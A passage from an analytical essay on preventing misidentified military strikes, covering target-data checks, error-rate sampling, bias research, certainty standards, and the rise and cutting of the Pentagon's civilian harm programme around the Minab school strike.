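| Who is arguing that we are wrong? | Assumptions that the whole team shares | Staff from outside the strike team | Mixed; real disagreement helps more than assigned disagreement |
| Can anyone who sees a civilian stop the strike? | Warnings that arrive late or never | False alarms that delay valid strikes | Individual cases only |

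### Dates, images and sources

Recording when a target's identity was last checked helps only if an old date triggers some action. A force could set its software to hold back any fixed target whose identity nobody has checked for a year, until an analyst compares the record with a current image and searches public sources. Checking 1,000 targets at 20 minutes each would take about 333 hours, or one 12-hour day for 28 analysts. They could do most of this work before a war starts.

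These comparisons are limited because, as Voss points out, a photograph captures one moment and can't show what is inside a building, and an enemy can plant false public information. A website therefore doesn't prove that a building is a school. But a listing that is several years old, together with a visible playground, would be hard to fake and is a good reason to delay the strike and look further.

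Voss suggests asking four questions about any piece of intelligence: what errors are common in that type of intelligence, how accurate this item is and why, what else could explain it, and what other intelligence could support or disprove it. An intercepted call, for example, shows at best what the speaker believes. If two fighters say on the phone that their commander is in a certain house, both may have heard it from the same person, so an analyst has to trace the claim back to whoever saw the commander. This can be slow because agencies hide their sources from one another, but an agency can often confirm that two reports share a source without naming it.

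### Asking for an error rate

A commander who relies on a detector or a scoring system needs its error rate for the current area, weather and sensor. Staff can estimate this by checking a random sample of its results by other means. If the true error rate is *e*, the chance of finding no errors in a sample of *n* is

$$(1-e)^n$$

If 5 percent of a system's results are wrong, a random sample of 59 has a less than 5 percent chance of containing no mistakes. Staff who check 59 random results and find no mistakes can therefore be fairly confident that fewer than 5 percent of the system's results are wrong. To be equally confident that fewer than 1 percent are wrong, they would need to check 299 random results and find no mistakes.

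The staff must check the system's results against a source other than its own data. If they check a video detector by watching the same video, they may repeat its mistakes. They also need a new sample of verified cases whenever someone lowers the detection threshold or moves the system to another region. In the first hours of a war they may not have such a sample, and they should then tell the commander that the error rate is unknown.

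### Tests of ways to reduce bias

In Uruzgan, the drone crew treated the absence of visible weapons as a sign that the passengers were hiding them. This is harder to do if a team writes down in advance what would count against its theory. For example, a team following a suspected bomber might agree to drop the identification if he turns out to work at an aid group's office.

The best-known formal method for comparing explanations is the analysis of competing hypotheses, which Richards Heuer developed at the CIA. Analysts list several explanations, mark how well each piece of evidence fits each one, and favour the explanation with the least evidence against it. This should show, for example, that a roundabout route is as consistent with a commuter as with a bomber.

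Experiments testing analysis of competing hypotheses with intelligence analysts have had disappointing results. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, randomly assigned 50 analysts to use the technique or not. The analysts trained in it did not follow all its steps. The evidence that it reduced confirmation bias was mixed, and it may have made their judgements less consistent and less accurate. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, found that analysts who used no particular method were slightly more accurate than those who used the technique.

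A statistical correction worked much better in the 2018 study. The researchers adjusted each analyst's probabilities so that they added up to 100 percent, then averaged them across analysts. This cut the average error by 61 percent. A commander could get some of the same benefit by asking several analysts for separate estimates before they discuss the target. Averaging would not help if all the analysts relied on the same false record.

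Training against bias has had some success outside intelligence work. *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge, 2019) studied 290 graduate students who took a single training session either before or after an unannounced business case. Those trained beforehand were 29 percent less likely to choose the inferior solution that confirmed their first hypothesis. If 70 of 100 untrained students chose it, about 50 of 100 trained students would. This is encouraging, but analyzing a business case is very different from interpreting drone footage.

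In *Productive conflict in group decision making*, Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) put 201 employees and managers into groups of three. Some groups contained people who really disagreed, and some used a devil's advocate, who was told to argue against the group's choice. Real disagreement did more to prevent a one-sided search for information. This suggests that a commander should look for someone who actually doubts the identification, or at least had no part in making it.

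In Uruzgan, the screeners and a military lawyer already had such doubts. In the Lieber Institute essay, Krebs proposes that armed forces make internal disagreements about drone video more visible. This would take little extra work, because staff would only have to pass on "one analyst sees a child, one does not" instead of merging the two views into "possible child".

After the Kabul strike, Lieutenant General Said made three recommendations for hurried strikes in cities: countering confirmation bias, sharing information better during the mission, and reviewing how teams check for civilians beforehand (Janes, *USAF inspector general recommends airstrike procedure changes*). The military acted on the first. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2026) found that the Joint Special Operations Command had developed its own bias training and made it part of mission rehearsals. In August 2023, the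 Army revived a school for red teams, which challenge a plan and look for other explanations, but it later stopped paying for the instructors.

Nobody has published evidence that these courses reduced the number of wrong strikes. In 2024, the auditor Government Accountability Office, which had earlier criticised the target database, recommended that the Pentagon set goals and measures to judge the effect of its civilian harm reforms, but the Pentagon rejected the recommendation.

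### Letting observers stop a strike

In both Uruzgan and Kabul, people who saw signs of children could not speak directly to whoever could stop the attack. Giving them a direct line would remove the delay of relaying a warning and the chance that someone in between softens it.

Letting more people stop a strike leads to more false alarms. If twenty people can each stop a strike, and each wrongly objects to 2 percent of valid strikes, they will interrupt about a third of all valid strikes. A force can reduce this problem by giving the power only to people who are watching the target, and by pausing the strike after a warning while the crew looks again. When the target is a parked car or a building, a one-minute pause usually does little harm.

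### How certain an attacker must be

A commander will still have some doubt after making all these checks, and the law sets no percentage for how much is acceptable. American policy has used a looser standard, "reasonable certainty", which the Kabul strike team thought it had met, and a stricter one, "near certainty". President Obama's 2013 rules for strikes outside active war zones required near certainty that the target was present and that the strike would not hurt civilians.

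Krebs cites the debate over these two phrases as evidence that the legal standard itself is uncertain. Voss describes a meeting where international experts could not agree on a standard, although every proposal included the word "reasonable", "honest" or both. Voss also quotes guidance from the International Committee of the Red Cross, which says the standard can't be as strict as in a criminal trial and should reflect the certainty reasonably achievable in the circumstances.

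A flexible standard makes sense because a soldier under fire can't investigate a target as thoroughly as a planner with a month to spare. But attackers create some of the circumstances themselves. Staff had little time to finalise the Minab target, for example, partly because their own government wanted an overwhelming attack within days. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that the school strike was not a blameless mistake, because customary law required US forces to do everything feasible to verify the target. Voss cites a review of NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia, which concluded that commanders must set up an effective system for gathering and evaluating information about targets. On that view, the duty to verify begins long before the day of the strike.

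A number would make the standard easier to discuss, since a 90 percent rule would openly accept up to ten wrong targets in 100. But the limit of ten holds only if the people estimating the probabilities are well calibrated. If strike teams were as overconfident as the officials in Friedman's survey, the same rule would allow about 40 wrong targets in 100.

The Pentagon planned in 2022 to standardise how staff describe certainty. The DoD Office of Inspector General found that the Joint Staff had spread common terms through military doctrine, which is only advisory, and had not defined how much confidence positive identification requires. The Joint Staff replied that the plan had asked only for common terms. In February 2026, the inspectors issued a separate classified report, *Management Advisory*. The recommendation in its title is that the department standardise its targeting terminology.

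### When waiting can cost lives

The main military objection to further checks is that delay can let a target escape or attack first. Officials told Bloomberg, in the account carried by the Los Angeles Times, that planners before the war with Iran were looking for strikes that would paralyse the Iranian military before it could respond. If a missile crew is about to fire, the people it is targeting could die while analysts spend an hour checking satellite images. Checks also occupy drones and analysts that may be needed elsewhere.

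The strength of this objection depends on the target. Counting only lives, a check is worth its delay if

$$(1-p)\,r\,C > p\,q\,D$$

Here *p* is the chance that the target is real, *r* is the chance that the check catches a mistake, and *C* is the number of civilians a mistaken strike would kill. If the target is real, *q* is the chance that it escapes or attacks during the check, and *D* is the number of people who would then die.

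Suppose the check catches 70 percent of mistakes. For a suspected car bomb, assume a mistaken strike would kill 10 civilians, and a real bomber has a 20 percent chance of getting away during the check and killing 50 people. For an old military building, assume a mistaken strike would kill 100 civilians, and waiting has a 1 percent chance of leading to 10 deaths if the building is still military.

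| Target | Chance that it is real | Expected lives saved by checking | Expected lives lost by checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected car bomb | 98% | 0.1 | 9.8 |
| Suspected car bomb | 9.5% | 6.3 | 1.0 |
| Old military building | 98% | 1.4 | 0.1 |

With these numbers, checking the car is worthwhile whenever the true chance is below about 41 percent. A team that is 98 percent sure of the car would therefore skip the check. That is a serious mistake if its evidence justifies only 9.5 percent, as in the earlier example of ten signs that all rest on one assumption. False confidence can thus lead a team to dismiss as a waste of time the check that would reveal its error.

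Checking the building is worthwhile even at 98 percent, because it will almost certainly still be there tomorrow. Delay is therefore a strong objection to checking moving targets that pose an immediate threat, but a weak one for most fixed targets.

The formula can't determine whether a strike is lawful. A commander who counted only lives could justify attacking a car that is probably harmless if the feared bombing would kill enough people. The law forbids that, because attackers must treat a person as a civilian when in doubt.

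Checks can make strikes more effective as well as protect civilians, because a bomb that hits the wrong building leaves the intended one standing. In early 2025, Central Command's leaders wrote that the Pentagon's civilian harm programme had "enhanced our precision and accuracy, making us more lethal", according to ProPublica's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026).

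### The American civilian harm programme

Congress told the Pentagon in 2018 to write a policy on civilian casualties. The Pentagon still had no such policy when General Said presented the findings on Kabul in November 2021. The next day, CIVIC (2021), an American group that works to protect civilians in war, again called for the policy's swift release.

In August 2022, the Pentagon published its Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan, which set out 133 actions to complete by the end of September 2025. Several matched the checks described here. Staff at the regional commands would map where civilians lived and which services they depended on, red teams would challenge identifications, and a database would record harm and its causes. In December 2023, the Pentagon issued the policy that Congress had asked for.

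By the end of 2024, the Pentagon had hired more than 160 people for this work, according to Just Security's *Congress Can Act Now on U.S. DoD Inspector's Report*, an analysis by a CIVIC staff member. A new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence had about 40 staff and had trained 212 people from the commands and other agencies. ProPublica puts the programme's cost at about $80 million a year, a tiny part of the defence budget.

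The programme had problems before it was cut. The DoD Office of Inspector General found that hiring was slow and that the steering committee did not say which office was responsible for each action until December 2024. Users who tested the harm database found it unusable. In February 2025, the inspectors considered the work on misidentification and bias only partly complete.

That month, the acting head of policy and the Army's leadership each proposed to shrink or abolish parts of the programme, which the Army called redundant. According to officials, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth thought the focus on civilians was "woke". He asked the top commanders to choose between cutting 65 percent of the staff, keeping only a small central office, and ending the programme. ProPublica reports that nine chose the first option, which preserved the most, and two rejected all three because they wanted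 to keep the whole programme. Central Command warned that cuts would increase the "risk of target misidentification". The commanders' view is more credible because they were contradicting a new defence secretary, although commanders often defend their own staff.

Hegseth made much deeper cuts than any of them had advised. In March 2025, Ismay and Khan reported in *Hegseth cuts Pentagon work on preventing civilian harm* that he was moving to close the offices responsible for that work. By the start of the war with Iran, about two dozen of the almost 200 people remained, some of them part-time. The centre's staff fell from 40 to nine.

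According to Admiral Cooper, Central Command's team fell from ten people to one. ProPublica puts the earlier number at 16, which may include unfilled posts, and reports that the command had said it needed at least nine people to function.

The cuts also led to a legal dispute. Federal law requires the Pentagon to have a civilian casualty policy and to operate the centre. The inspectors concluded that the Pentagon "may not comply" with its own policy because it lacks the people and tools. Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, answered that the Pentagon had met the law's requirements by naming a responsible official and keeping full-time staff at the centre. The inspectors rejected this because the law also assigns the official and the centre specific tasks. Just Security says the report found that the Pentagon is breaking the law, which is stronger than the inspectors' own wording.

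### Would a review have caught the Minab error?

The cuts only partly explain why no civilian harm team reviewed the Minab school. Officials told Bloomberg that someone had also decided to leave the group out of the planning. Such reviews were not mandatory, but they had become routine. The Los Angeles Times account leaves open whether a review would have raised questions about the site.

Reviewers who mapped the area from commercial images and business listings would have had a good chance of finding the school. The no-strike list would probably not have helped them, because it shares a database with the false label.

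The reviewers would also have needed enough time. Ten people sharing 1,000 targets over ten 12-hour days would have had 72 minutes for each target, while one person would have had about seven. Someone would then have had to act on the warning, and commanders had reportedly bypassed other warnings about old data. If each of four steps (reaching the site, using the right sources, noticing the school and persuading a commander) had an 80 percent chance of success, the review would have had only a 41 percent chance of preventing the strike.

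The real chance that a fully staffed team would have caught the error is unknown, because the Pentagon has not published how many wrong targets such teams caught. A 41 percent chance of saving more than 150 people would still have been well worth an hour's work. The cuts removed a chance to catch the error, but the public evidence doesn't establish that they caused the deaths.

Software may make these reviews faster. According to The Intercept, an AI assistant developed by the centre cut the time needed to produce civilian assessments by 97 percent during an Army exercise. At that rate, a five-hour assessment would take nine minutes. The figure measures only speed, and an assistant that drew on an outdated record would still produce a wrong assessment.

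### The programme at the end of 2026

In April 2026, Colby proposed restarting the programme with 70 full-time staff, about 35 percent of its former size and the same share that would have remained under the option nine commanders chose a year earlier. The plan would let every regional command rebuild its team and move the centre from the Army to the Joint Staff. In late August, WNMU-FM's *Pentagon explores partially restoring civilian protection program* (2026) reported that the Pentagon was still exploring the restoration.

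Signs since then have been mixed. In September, the United States sent no delegation to a meeting at NATO headquarters on protecting civilians, although the meeting was part of an international effort it had helped found (Allam and Rose, 2026, *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians*). In October, Central Command held a symposium on reducing civilian harm with technical experts and some foreign allies, according to The Straits Times.

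Congress provided $11.6 million for the work in the 2026 budget year, compared with the $72.8 million the Pentagon had once estimated it needed. The Pentagon's request for 2027 apparently contained no dedicated money. By early December, the Pentagon did not appear to have announced a decision on Colby's proposal. Its review of the civilian harm policy was due by 31 December.

Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, told the Army secretary in May that he was "in violation of the law right now on civilian harm". Smith is in line to chair the committee from January 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026).
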